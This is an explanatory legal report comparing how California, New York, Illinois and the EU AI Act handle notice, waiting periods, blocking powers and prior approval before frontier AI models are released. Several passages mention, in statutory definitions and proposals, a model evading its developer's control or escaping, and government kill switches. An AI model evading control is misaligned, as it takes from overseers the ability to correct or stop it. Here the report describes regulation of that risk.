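# Waiting periods and regulators' power to delay the release of frontier AI models

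## Notices, waiting periods, blocking powers and prior approval

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of current capability, such as the largest systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so most laws identify these models by the amount of computation used to train them. California and New York set the threshold at more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. The European Union's AI Act applies its safety duties from 10^25, unless the regulator grants a waiver. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold must report on it to the public or a regulator around the time of release. The laws differ considerably on whether anyone can then delay the release.

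As of December 2026, the frontier notice duties in EU and US state law contain no waiting period, so a developer that has given notice may release its model. Powers to intervene differ greatly. The European Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, while the American states rely mainly on fines. The federal government has no dedicated statute and has used export controls.

Tam's *United States*, an autumn 2026 survey for the law firm Baker McKenzie, found several bipartisan proposals in Congress for evaluation before deployment and for suspending dangerous systems, but none of them had become law. On 30 November Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was still asking Congress to pass similar legislation. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) describes the EU duties as they stood in January 2026, with enforcement due from August. The only pre-release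 period it mentions is a recommendation about testing time.

In 2023 OpenAI openly argued for licensing powerful models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. In 2024, California's SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. The state laws that did pass, in California, New York and Illinois, rely instead on transparency, published safety frameworks and incident reports. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that this is the right place to start because prescriptive rules can't keep up with the technology.

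### Four legal devices and three questions

Almost any release law can be classified by whether the notice makes release unlawful for a time, who has to act to prevent release, and what happens if the regulator never answers.

A notice is information about a model that a developer must by law publish or give to a regulator. The notice required by California's SB 53 (text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) is typical. A developer must publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with" deploying a new frontier model or a substantially changed version of an existing one. The report includes the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also include summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk (roughly, a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage,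 from one incident).

Because of the word "concurrently", a developer who posts the report and opens the model to customers in the same minute has complied. Deleting the word would change little, since "before" with no minimum interval allows a gap of five minutes. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) describes the Illinois reports as due before deployment, also with no number of days specified.

A waiting period is a fixed time after notice during which releasing the model is unlawful, even if no official has reviewed the file or made a decision. EU lawyers call it a standstill. When it ends, release becomes lawful unless someone has used a separate power to prevent it.

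Companies can sign the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Kodama and Chen report that the Code recommends giving a model's evaluators at least twenty business days of access before release. This period is for testing, and the Code doesn't make it a mandatory wait. The evaluators may be the developer's own staff. A developer who gives them only fifteen days may have to explain why the testing was adequate, but releasing the model on day sixteen wouldn't be unlawful just because the evaluators had fewer than twenty days.

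Blocking power is the power of a regulator or court to forbid, restrict or reverse a release through a case-by-case decision. A release is blocked only if someone acts, and it matters a lot who can. Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill under which, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), only the Department of Commerce could seek to halt a model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. The risk would have to be foreseeable, near-term and catastrophic, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. An agency that can issue the order itself on a looser standard also has blocking power, but of a very different kind in practice.

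Under a prior approval rule, releasing a model is unlawful until a regulator approves it. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would impose such a rule. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, companies would need authorisation from a new federal department to develop or distribute qualifying models, and each of those models would need approval before deployment. The bill remains in committee.

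| | Is release unlawful for a time? | Who must act to prevent release? | What if the regulator is silent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | No | Nobody can, on the strength of the notice alone | Release goes ahead |
| Waiting period | Yes, for the fixed time | Nobody during the wait; afterwards, someone with a separate power | Release goes ahead when the time expires |
| Blocking power | Only once a decision forbids it | The regulator or a court | Release goes ahead |
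| Prior approval | Yes, until the regulator approves | Nobody; the developer must obtain a yes | Release stays unlawful |

Waiting periods and prior approval both prevent a developer from releasing a model right after filing. If the regulator doesn't respond, the developer can release the model once a waiting period ends, but must keep waiting if prior approval is required. This difference also determines who bears the consequences when the regulator is short of staff: the public, if models are released without proper review, or developers, if their filings sit in a queue.

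A statute's wording can make it hard to tell a waiting period from prior approval. If a statute treats sixty days of silence from the regulator as approval, it turns prior approval into a sixty-day wait plus a power to refuse. A waiting period that the regulator can extend without limit comes close to prior approval, and is arguably worse, since the regulator can keep extending it and so block a release without ever having to give reasons.

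### How the four come apart

These devices can be used separately, and a stricter one does not necessarily include the milder ones. California requires notice without a waiting period. American merger control imposes a waiting period, but the agencies cannot block a merger themselves and must go to court if they still object when the period ends.

A government can have the power to block a model without requiring developers to give notice. On 12 June 2026 the US government issued an export control directive that, according to CSIS, blocked access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models for people who were not US citizens. No federal frontier law had required Anthropic to notify a regulator of those models first. Without such a requirement, officials have to find out about a model some other way, which is one reason drafters usually pair a blocking power with a reporting duty.

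Section 1428 of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* forbids a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. This resembles prior approval because release is unlawful until the developer files. But the developer can lift the ban by filing, so the requirement is best thought of as a notice duty with a harsher penalty. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contact people, and the company renews it every two years or when the facts change. A firm that filed in January therefore has nothing new to wait for when it finishes a model in March.

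### What counts as release

Release means making a model available to people outside the developer. The legal terms are "deploying" a model in US laws and "placing it on the market" or "making it available" in EU law. All the measures above depend on release, so a developer needs to know exactly when it happens, which is less obvious in borderline cases.

Under California's definition, which New York copied word for word, a developer deploys a frontier model when it lets a third party use, modify or copy the model, or combine it with other software. This clearly covers both access through an API, the interface by which a customer's software sends requests to a model on the developer's machines, and the publication of open weights, which lets anyone download the model's parameters. The statutes treat the two alike, but a developer can switch off an API within hours and cannot recall weights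 that others have already copied. An order that arrives a week after an open-weights release can therefore do little more than stop the developer from distributing the model further.

The notice requirement is hard to apply when a developer gives selected partners access to a model. Both statutes exclude giving a model to a third party "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating" it, so giving it to a firm that tests it for dangerous abilities does not trigger the notice. Giving it to a bank to build into its fraud software does, even if the bank is the only customer, because the definition sets no minimum number of users. In many early-access programmes, a few dozen companies use the model for real work and also send back comments. Whether the exclusion applies then depends on which purpose is primary, and a developer and an attorney general might well disagree about that.

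Developers also use their own models internally, often to write code or help with research on the next one. The state definitions don't count internal use as deployment, however heavy it is, because no third party is involved. But under AGORA's text of SB 53, a large developer must still send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets. The EU AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

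So the trigger for notice is narrower than the danger the statutes describe. California's definition of catastrophic risk covers a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, and it includes a model evading its developer's control, which can happen on the developer's own servers before release. A waiting period that begins with notice and ends with release would give outsiders time to examine the risks of public access to the model, but it would do little about a model already in use inside the company.

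*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a "speed limit" on AI systems building their own successors. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a developer with a much more capable model would initially have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to advance its next frontier models, except for safety work, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. This waiting period applies to one kind of internal use, not to the public launch. Amodei also wants regulators to have a separate power to block training, internal use and release.

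### An invented case

To compare the regimes, suppose that a large developer, with revenue well above $500 million, finishes training a model on 1 February 2027. The model exceeds every compute threshold. Staff begin using it internally on 10 February, and the company plans to release it to the public through an API on 1 April, in the United States and the EU simultaneously. The New York and Illinois laws would already be in effect, since both start on 1 January 2027.

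A notice duty like California's, with no waiting period, determines when the company must publish its report but doesn't delay the release. If the company releases the model on 1 April, it can publish the report the same day. If it lets ten business customers use the model for their own work from 1 March, the report is due on 1 March instead.

If the law also imposed a thirty-day waiting period, the company could keep its release date by giving notice on 2 March. If it weren't ready to give notice until 20 March, release would slip to 19 April without any official having acted. A sixty-day wait would be harder to meet, because notice would be due on 31 January, the day before training ends. The company would have to either describe a model it had not finished or tested in its final form, or accept a later launch. The effect of a waiting period therefore depends on how early the law allows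 notice as well as on the length of the wait.

If the regulator has a blocking power, a company that plans to release a model on 1 April can do so unless the regulator orders it not to. The order might come on 31 March or, if the power covers models already on the market, on 15 April, when customers already rely on the API. If the law requires prior approval, the company can't release the model until the regulator approves it, even if the regulator still hasn't responded by 1 April.

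Amodei's wait would apply to using the model to work on its successor, rather than to the public launch. If the wait began with internal use on 10 February, the company could not use the model for that work until 11 April at the earliest, or 11 May under the longer wait. It could still launch the model publicly on 1 April. Under current state laws, staff can use the model for any purpose during the fifty days before launch. Depending on where the reporting quarter falls, California's first summary of the risks from that use may arrive after the launch.

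## US state laws that require notice but no wait

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier models. The laws share so much wording that one document can satisfy most of their publication requirements for developers. In the hypothetical case, a report published on 1 April, the day of release, meets the timing rule in all three states.

Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed the first of these laws, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law took effect on 1 January 2026. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature to change it. She signed the changes on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Governor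 JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Illinois duties on safety frameworks and audits begin in 2028, a year after the rest of the law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

### What developers must publish and file

Illinois sets the same compute threshold as California and New York, and all three laws put heavier duties on "large" developers. A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

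The transparency report, which goes on the developer's own website, must also give the languages and output types the model supports and a way to contact the company. A large developer's risk summaries must include the results of its assessments, how much outside evaluators were involved, and what else it did to follow its safety framework. A system card, the technical document that developers often publish with a new model, counts as the report if it contains all this. Developers may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they removed, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years.

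The enrolled text of Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the report "before, or concurrently with" deployment, as do the laws in California and New York. LegiScan's summary makes the Illinois rule sound stricter than it is by saying the reports are due before deployment. The act also requires machine-readable risk summaries, and it doesn't count giving a model to outsiders mainly for research as deployment.

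A developer must also produce a new report when it releases a "substantially modified" version of an existing model. None of the three statutes defines the phrase. They require large developers to explain in their frameworks how they decide that a model has changed enough to need a new report, so these companies largely set their own threshold.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
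|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Report due | Before or at deployment | Before or at deployment | Before or at deployment |
| Where the report goes | Developer's website | Developer's website | Developer's website |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and attorney general |
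| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Company registration | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Yearly from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Who can sue for the penalty | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

No official has to receive or read the transparency report before the model is released. The state offices receive periodic summaries of risk from internal use and reports of critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The state offices must review incident reports and may pass them on to other parts of government, but the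 statutes give these offices no power over the model itself. They learn about a new model at its public release, unless an incident report or a summary of internal use has already covered it.

### Registration in New York and Illinois

New York's ban on operating without a current disclosure statement is the part of these laws that looks most like a licence. Illinois has a nearly identical ban, and both states also require the developer to have paid its share of the regulator's costs. On paper, a lapsed filing makes it unlawful to serve New York customers. The ban covers developing a model as well as operating one, so it applies to training and internal use in the state, neither of which triggers a transparency report.

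The ban is weak in practice. The office can impose a penalty of $1,000 a day for a missing statement, after notice and a hearing, and collect any unpaid share of costs. If the company in the invented case let its New York filing lapse on 1 April, the day of release, and filed again on 1 May, it would owe $30,000. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in more than $1.3 million a day. Neither statute gives the office an express power to reject a complete statement or to order a model offline while the statement is missing.

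New York's office can also make rules, a power that *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists among the act's departures from California's law. Under section 1429 of the amended act, as printed by the New York State Senate, the office may consider further reporting or publication requirements, such as having developers send it their frameworks. It could arguably require the transparency report thirty days before release, since a rule about when to report is a reporting requirement. But the statute allows publication "concurrently" with deployment, and a developer could argue in court that the office can't override it. A rule banning release during those thirty days would be even harder to defend, because it would restrict deployment as well as require information. New York would probably need a new statute to impose a waiting period.

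### Fines and injunctions

Each state's attorney general can sue a large developer for penalties if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a materially misleading statement about risk, fails to report an incident, or doesn't follow its own framework. In Illinois, the attorney general can also sue a developer that fails to get the yearly audit. Nobody else can sue for these penalties.

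All three laws require every frontier developer to publish a transparency report, but their penalty clauses cover only large frontier developers. A start-up with $300 million in revenue could train a model above the compute threshold and release it without a report, and it would not face a civil penalty under those clauses.

For the smallest company that counts as large, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue. A developer that expects to lose weeks of sales by delaying a launch might pay the fine instead. The caps apply per violation, and the statutes don't explain how to count violations, so an aggressive attorney general might push the total higher. Even so, fines alone seem unlikely to stop a release that a company really wants to make.

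An injunction (a court order to do or stop doing something) would matter more, but none of the three acts expressly allows the attorney general to seek one against a release. In California the omission looks deliberate, because SB 53 does let an employee who suffers retaliation for reporting a danger ask a court for an injunction, which stays in force while the employer appeals.

An attorney general could still argue that a developer who keeps violating a state's frontier act falls under another state law that allows injunctions. California's Unfair Competition Law lets the attorney general seek injunctions against unlawful business practices, and section 63(12) of New York's Executive Law does the same for repeated or persistent illegality in business. In the text on AGORA, the duties in SB 53 add to those under other laws and don't limit existing remedies. The New York and Illinois acts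 have similar provisions.

A court would most naturally order the company to publish a missing report or file a registration that had lapsed. The company would comply, and the model would stay available. To keep a model off the market, the attorney general would need to show that the release itself was a violation. One plausible candidate under the frontier acts is a release that breaks the developer's own framework.

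### When a developer's own framework forbids release

A frontier AI framework is a document in which a developer explains how it identifies models that could pose a catastrophic risk and what it does about them. SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish one. The framework must cover ten topics, including the capability thresholds the company uses, its safeguards, and how it reviews both when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively internally. California and Illinois require a description of how the developer "approaches" these topics, while New York requires a description "in detail" of how the developer "handles" them, which should leave slightly less room for empty language.

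A developer must comply with its own written framework, so a voluntary promise in it becomes a legal duty. Suppose the company's framework commits it not to release any model that can give expert-level help with a biological weapon until certain safeguards pass their tests. On 20 March, the company finds that its new model has this ability and that the safeguards fail. If it still releases the model on 1 April, it violates the California and New York laws, even if its transparency report is complete. The same would be true under Illinois law from 2028.

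So these laws can forbid a release as well as require transparency. But the company writes the prohibition, which weakens it in several ways.

The statutes require a company to describe its thresholds and safeguards, but they don't require any threshold above which it must hold a model back. A commitment that senior staff will "consider" the test results before launch would be very hard to break. The law may even encourage vague commitments, since only precise ones expose the company to fines. Customers, employees and journalists push companies to be more precise, because they can compare published frameworks. It's hard to know which pressure is stronger.

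The company can also weaken its framework before a release and disclose the change afterwards, because all three laws allow thirty days after a material change to publish the new version and a justification. For example, it could drop the biological weapons commitment on 25 March, release the model on 1 April, and publish the change as late as 24 April. Hiding the change completely would be difficult, because the report of 1 April has to summarise the risk assessments and the steps taken under the framework, and a misleading statement about compliance is a separate violation. But if the company reports honestly what it did, it can probably make the release lawful by changing the framework, without anyone's approval. A legislature could close this gap without much added burden by providing that a weaker commitment takes effect only some weeks after publication.

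The attorney general may also learn of the 20 March test results too late to act on them, since the report may not appear until launch day. An employee is the most likely source of an earlier warning. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks if they tell the attorney general, with reasonable cause, that the company has violated the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public. If an employee reported the results on 25 March, the attorney general could at least warn the company and perhaps ask for an injunction under general law. New York's protection for employees is weaker. The RAISE Act protected them against retaliation before it was amended, according to a summary in the National Law Review, but the amended act has no section on this. Other employment law may help.

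Without a tip, any enforcement will come after the launch. A fine can still deter the next release, and a company's safety staff can cite the threat of one in internal arguments.

### The release bans that California and New York dropped

California and New York both came close to enacting laws against releasing dangerous models. SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024, would have forbidden a developer to make a covered model available for commercial or public use if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or materially enable a critical harm. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, would have forbidden a large developer to deploy a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

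Neither ban required a waiting period or a regulator's approval. The developer would have judged the risk itself, and the state could have challenged that judgement in court.

An early copy of the RAISE bill from the New York State Senate defined critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damages. The harm had to involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model acting with limited human intervention in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The amended act's definition of "catastrophic risk" is somewhat broader, because it lowers the threshold to more than 50 people and adds a model evading control. But the amended act requires the developer to assess and describe that risk, whereas the earlier text would have made it a reason not to release the model.

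Lawmakers also replaced much of the rest of the act with text from California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The earlier version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations whose training compute cost more than $100 million. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* gives that version's maximum penalties as $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, ten times the present figures. The earlier version also counted the theft or escape of a model's weights as a reportable incident. Now unauthorised access to the weights, or their theft, is reportable as such only if it leads to death or bodily injury, so the report comes too late to help prevent that harm.

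All that remains of the release ban is a statement in the legislative findings of both SB 53 and the RAISE Act that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". A developer can't violate findings, which only explain why a legislature acted.

According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), Newsom said he vetoed SB 1047 because it imposed strict standards based on a model's size without adequately considering whether anyone was using the system in a high-risk setting. That reason doesn't fit well with SB 53, which he signed a year later and which also selects models by the size of their training run, regardless of where customers use them. The real difference between the bills seems to be the burden on developers, since publishing an assessment costs much less than defending in court the judgement that a risk was reasonable.

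Hochul's objection is better. In her signing memorandum for the RAISE Act, she wrote that the bill would impose broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity". A developer would have struggled to know in advance what a court would call an unreasonable risk, because there is no agreed way to measure the chance that a model helps someone build a weapon. The usual reply is that courts routinely apply standards of reasonableness in negligence cases, and companies manage to live with them. Her objection supports a more precise ban, such as one tied to named capabilities and safeguards, but it doesn't explain why the final act contains no ban.

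Lobbying probably explains more of it. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry, which conflicted with the sponsors' wish for stronger rules. One sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, still welcomed the result, saying it had "raised the floor". In California, Senator Scott Wiener, who had also written SB 1047, presented SB 53 as a way to strengthen public trust without stifling innovation, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. The firm also reported that analysts thought the bill was more likely to survive the governor's review because it replaced engineering mandates with standard disclosures. Pritzker made a similar case in Illinois. According to the Daily Herald, he called for "thoughtful guardrails" that would benefit both industry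 and the public, and complained that Congress had been unwilling to pass a similar law.

Under the old bans, an attorney general could have argued that a release was illegal even if the company had promised nothing. Losing that option is a real loss, but the case would still have needed evidence about the model, and without a gap between notice and release, that evidence would often have arrived after the launch. The bans would have worked mainly by deterrence, with companies holding back doubtful models for fear of a lawsuit. New York weakened that deterrent further by cutting the penalties to a tenth of their original size when it removed its ban.

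### Audits and California's September 2026 laws

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two more bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, on AI auditing. SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent verification organisations, which are assessors with a state credential. AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and, from that date, bars anyone not on it from auditing compliance with state law.

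Neither law adds a step before release. The bar in AB 1405 applies to auditors, so it doesn't affect a developer that hires none. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, developers don't need an audit to do business in California, and the California State Senate calls the SB 813 framework voluntary in a press release. However, Mondaq reports that under one of the laws an audit can help reduce a company's legal liability for harm, so some developers may choose to have one before a launch.

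Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, argued that the state can't let industry "grade its own homework" (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills because they would create a separate California regime while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported both bills and asked Congress for mandatory national requirements based on what models can do.

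Illinois goes further by requiring large developers, from 2028, to hire an independent auditor every year, rather than before each release. The auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with its framework and reporting duties and examines its internal controls. The company then has thirty days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. In the invented case, the model would have been on the market for nine months before the audit duty began. An auditor who found that the company had ignored its own framework could report this, which would help the attorney general seek a fine, but couldn't delay the next model's release.

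On 18 September Newsom signed Executive Order N-9-26, which, according to Mondaq, brings forward some of the deadlines in the new laws by about a year and convenes experts to recommend how to strengthen the state's existing laws. Possible measures under the order include placing verification organisations inside frontier AI companies and developing a "kill switch" verified by the government. The kill switch would be similar to the shutdown requirement in the bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. Assessors inside a company could learn about a dangerous model well before its release, which the present laws don't ensure, but California would still have to give someone the power to act on their findings.

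## The EU AI Office: what it is told and what it can stop

Unlike California, the EU already has an authority that can act on a dangerous model. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, learns about the largest ones well before launch, sometimes before training has finished. The Commission can demand access to a model, test it, and ask the developer to restrict or withdraw it. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover.

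No rule links the timing of the notice to the timing of the release. The Commission's powers over a model already on the EU market are fairly clear, but it is legally unclear whether the Commission can forbid a launch in advance, and no court has ruled on this.

### What developers must file

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on developers of models "with systemic risk", its class for the most capable general-purpose models. A model enters this class by default when it reaches the Act's compute threshold, and the Commission can add others with a comparable impact. The European Commission's text of *Article 52* requires the developer to notify the Commission "without delay", and at the latest two weeks after the model meets the threshold or the developer learns that it will.

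The second trigger usually comes first, because companies reserve computing capacity for a big training run long in advance and so normally know before training ends that the model will pass the threshold. The European Commission made this point in its early 2025 questions and answers, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, and added that the AI Office expects discussions to start early in development. If the company in the invented case settled the size of its training run on 1 October 2026, its notification would be due by 15 October, five and a half months before the launch planned for 1 April 2027.

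The AI Office gets far more warning than any American state, but the notification contains little information. The provider has to show that the model meets the threshold, and a figure for training compute is normally enough. Article 52 doesn't require the provider to submit test results, describe safeguards or give a launch date, and a model halfway through training has no final test results yet.

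A developer can argue that its model, despite its size, exceptionally poses no systemic risk, but it must still notify the Commission and submit its arguments with the notification. If the Commission finds them too weak, the model remains classified as having systemic risk. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer, and the developer doesn't have to hold the model back while it waits. Open-source developers must also notify. Their licence exempts them from some documentation duties only if the model has no systemic risk.

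If a developer fails to notify, the Commission can designate the model on its own initiative. When the Commission bases a designation on its own criteria, the developer must wait six months before asking for a reassessment and must give new reasons.

The more informative document is the model report, required by the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice. In it, the developer describes the risks it found, what it did about them, and why it considers the remaining risks acceptable. The developer must also describe how it has used the model and expects to use it, including in building or checking other models, and outline the techniques it intends to use to develop the model further over the next six months (quoted in Pistillo, 2025, *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*).

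A signatory must give the AI Office this report by the time it places the model on the EU market. The signatory may take up to 15 business days longer if it promptly sends an interim report and the AI Office agrees that it is acting in good faith. In the invented case, the full report is due on 1 April, or on 22 April with the extension.

This exception makes it harder for the AI Office to review a model before release, since the office could have only the interim version of the report until three weeks after launch. Even without the extension, the developer can submit the report on launch day, as with the transparency reports in the American states. The main advantage over those reports is that a regulator receives this one, largely unredacted.

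Under the measures Pistillo quotes, the Code also allows signatories to proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. This rule has the same weakness as the state laws on frameworks, because developers make that judgement against criteria they have largely written themselves. The AI Office can at least check the judgement by testing the model.

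*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the Code's signatories. X signed only the Safety and Security chapter, the one relevant here, and Meta did not sign any of it. Meta must still assess and reduce systemic risks under Article 55 of the Act and produce its documentation on request, but it has not promised to send a model report by launch day.

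### Alerts, questions and tests

Besides what developers choose to file, the Commission can draw on advice from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, which held its first meeting before enforcement began, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 90*, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk class. The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons.

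An alert doesn't affect the model's availability. Once the Commission has informed a board of representatives from the member states, the alert allows it to use its other powers, but it doesn't have to do so by any date. It can also use those powers without an alert. An alert is probably most useful as evidence, since a developer will find it harder to call a measure arbitrary if independent experts have already described the risk in writing.

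*Article 91* lets the European Commission request the documentation that the Act requires and any other information it needs to assess compliance. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and mention the fines for wrong, incomplete or misleading answers. The Commission decides how long the deadline is.

According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office titled its first requests "Simple request for information". The word "simple" could mislead a model developer. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that under the separate rules for AI systems (finished products such as a chatbot, as opposed to the model inside), a company need not answer a simple request, though it can be fined for a misleading reply. Article 91, however, obliges model developers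 to answer, and the Commission can fine them if they don't.

The AI Office can also test a model directly. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 92*, it must first consult the board of member states, and it must be either checking compliance after a request for information proved insufficient or investigating systemic risks at EU level. Only the compliance ground depends on an earlier request, so in an urgent case the AI Office could test for systemic risk without requesting information first. It can ask for access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code, and the Commission can appoint outside experts to run the tests.

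Orrick's *The EU AI Act* says that the Commission can't directly conduct interviews or inspections when it supervises a model, although it can under the EU's digital markets and services laws. When the same company builds both the model and the product, the AI Office supervises the product too, and Mondaq reports that it can then inspect premises and interview people. Inspecting a chatbot could reveal a good deal about the model behind it, but the developer would probably object if the Commission used those findings in a case about the model.

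Staff numbers may limit the AI Office more than the law does. Its evaluation unit had 36 people shortly before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Act sets no deadline for finishing an evaluation, and the model stays available during the evaluation.

### The measures in Article 93

A developer can lawfully keep selling its model throughout an investigation. That can change only under Article 93. In the European Commission's text of *Article 93*, the Commission may, "where necessary and appropriate", request a provider to:

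- (a) take appropriate measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and having a representative in the EU
- (b) mitigate risks, where an Article 92 evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level
- (c) restrict the making available of the model on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

The AI Act's conditions for intervening seem backwards. The Commission can make a developer add a safeguard only if it has finished an evaluation and has a serious, substantiated concern, but it can make the developer take the model off the market whenever this is necessary and appropriate.

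On a literal reading, the Commission could order a withdrawal without testing anything. A developer's lawyers would reply that EU law requires every measure to be proportionate, and that "necessary" already means no milder measure would work. A withdrawal isn't necessary if a new filter would remove the danger, and that is hard to know without testing the model. It would also be strange if the Commission could avoid the evidence requirement in (b) by choosing the harsher option.

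Still, there are sensible reasons for leaving the evaluation out of (c). If (c) required one, a developer could protect its model from restriction by refusing access. An actual incident will also sometimes be better evidence than a test. The most plausible reading is that the Commission can restrict a model without an evaluation, but needs other solid evidence and must explain why mitigation would not be enough.

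Another oddity is that (a) covers Articles 53 and 54 but not Article 55, which contains the duties on systemic risk. If a developer's risk assessment is poor, the Commission can't use (a) to make the developer improve it. It can fine the developer for the infringement, carry out an evaluation and use (b), or go straight to (c). This gap makes the looser wording of (c) more important.

### How a "request" binds

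Measures that the Commission "requests" under Article 93 are in effect obligatory, because *Article 101* allows it to fine a developer that intentionally or negligently fails to comply. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer that kept selling the model after receiving a formal request would have difficulty claiming that it did so by accident.

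For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum fine is €300 million, about a hundred times New York's cap for a repeat violation. The EU's two limits, 3% of turnover and €15 million, are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, the €15 million limit applies, so a small developer with a very large model can be fined a larger share of its turnover. Unlike the state penalty clauses, the EU's fines apply to frontier developers of any size.

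It's less clear what happens if a developer pays the fine and carries on. Article 101 mentions a "periodic penalty payment", the daily sum that EU regulators often use to force compliance, but only in a sentence about fixing amounts. It doesn't expressly grant the power to impose such a payment, and it sets no rate. The Commission could presumably open new proceedings over the continued refusal. It has no technical means of switching a model off, so it relies on the developer preferring to comply.

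Developers can also settle. Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer of a model with systemic risk offers commitments to mitigate that risk, the Commission can make them binding and declare that there are no further grounds for action, which gives the developer some assurance that the case is over.

Article 101 of the AI Act also doesn't list breaking a binding commitment as grounds for a fine, though EU competition law expressly does. The Commission could argue that breaking the commitment infringes the Act, or it could reopen the matter and request a measure, which it could enforce with a fine. A careful official would want the decision that makes a commitment binding to state the consequences of breaking it.

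A commitment could also create a waiting period for one model, though the Act itself contains none. If a developer offered not to launch in the EU until a safeguard had passed its tests, or until thirty days after the AI Office received the results, the Commission could make that promise binding.

### Hearings, urgency and the courts

A developer normally has the right to comment before the Commission acts. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* reproduces the provision, which applies Article 18 of the EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation, the law national authorities use to police unsafe products. Article 18 requires an authority to state the exact grounds for a measure and give the company at least ten working days to respond.

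The same article lets the authority act before hearing the company if the danger to health, safety or another protected interest leaves no time. The authority must then hear the company as soon as possible and review the measure promptly. Orrick likewise says the right to be heard applies "except in an emergency". So the ten days need not delay a measure against a model that is about to cause serious harm. But Article 94 applies these rules only with the necessary changes, and the Commission has yet to show how it would use the exception for an AI model.

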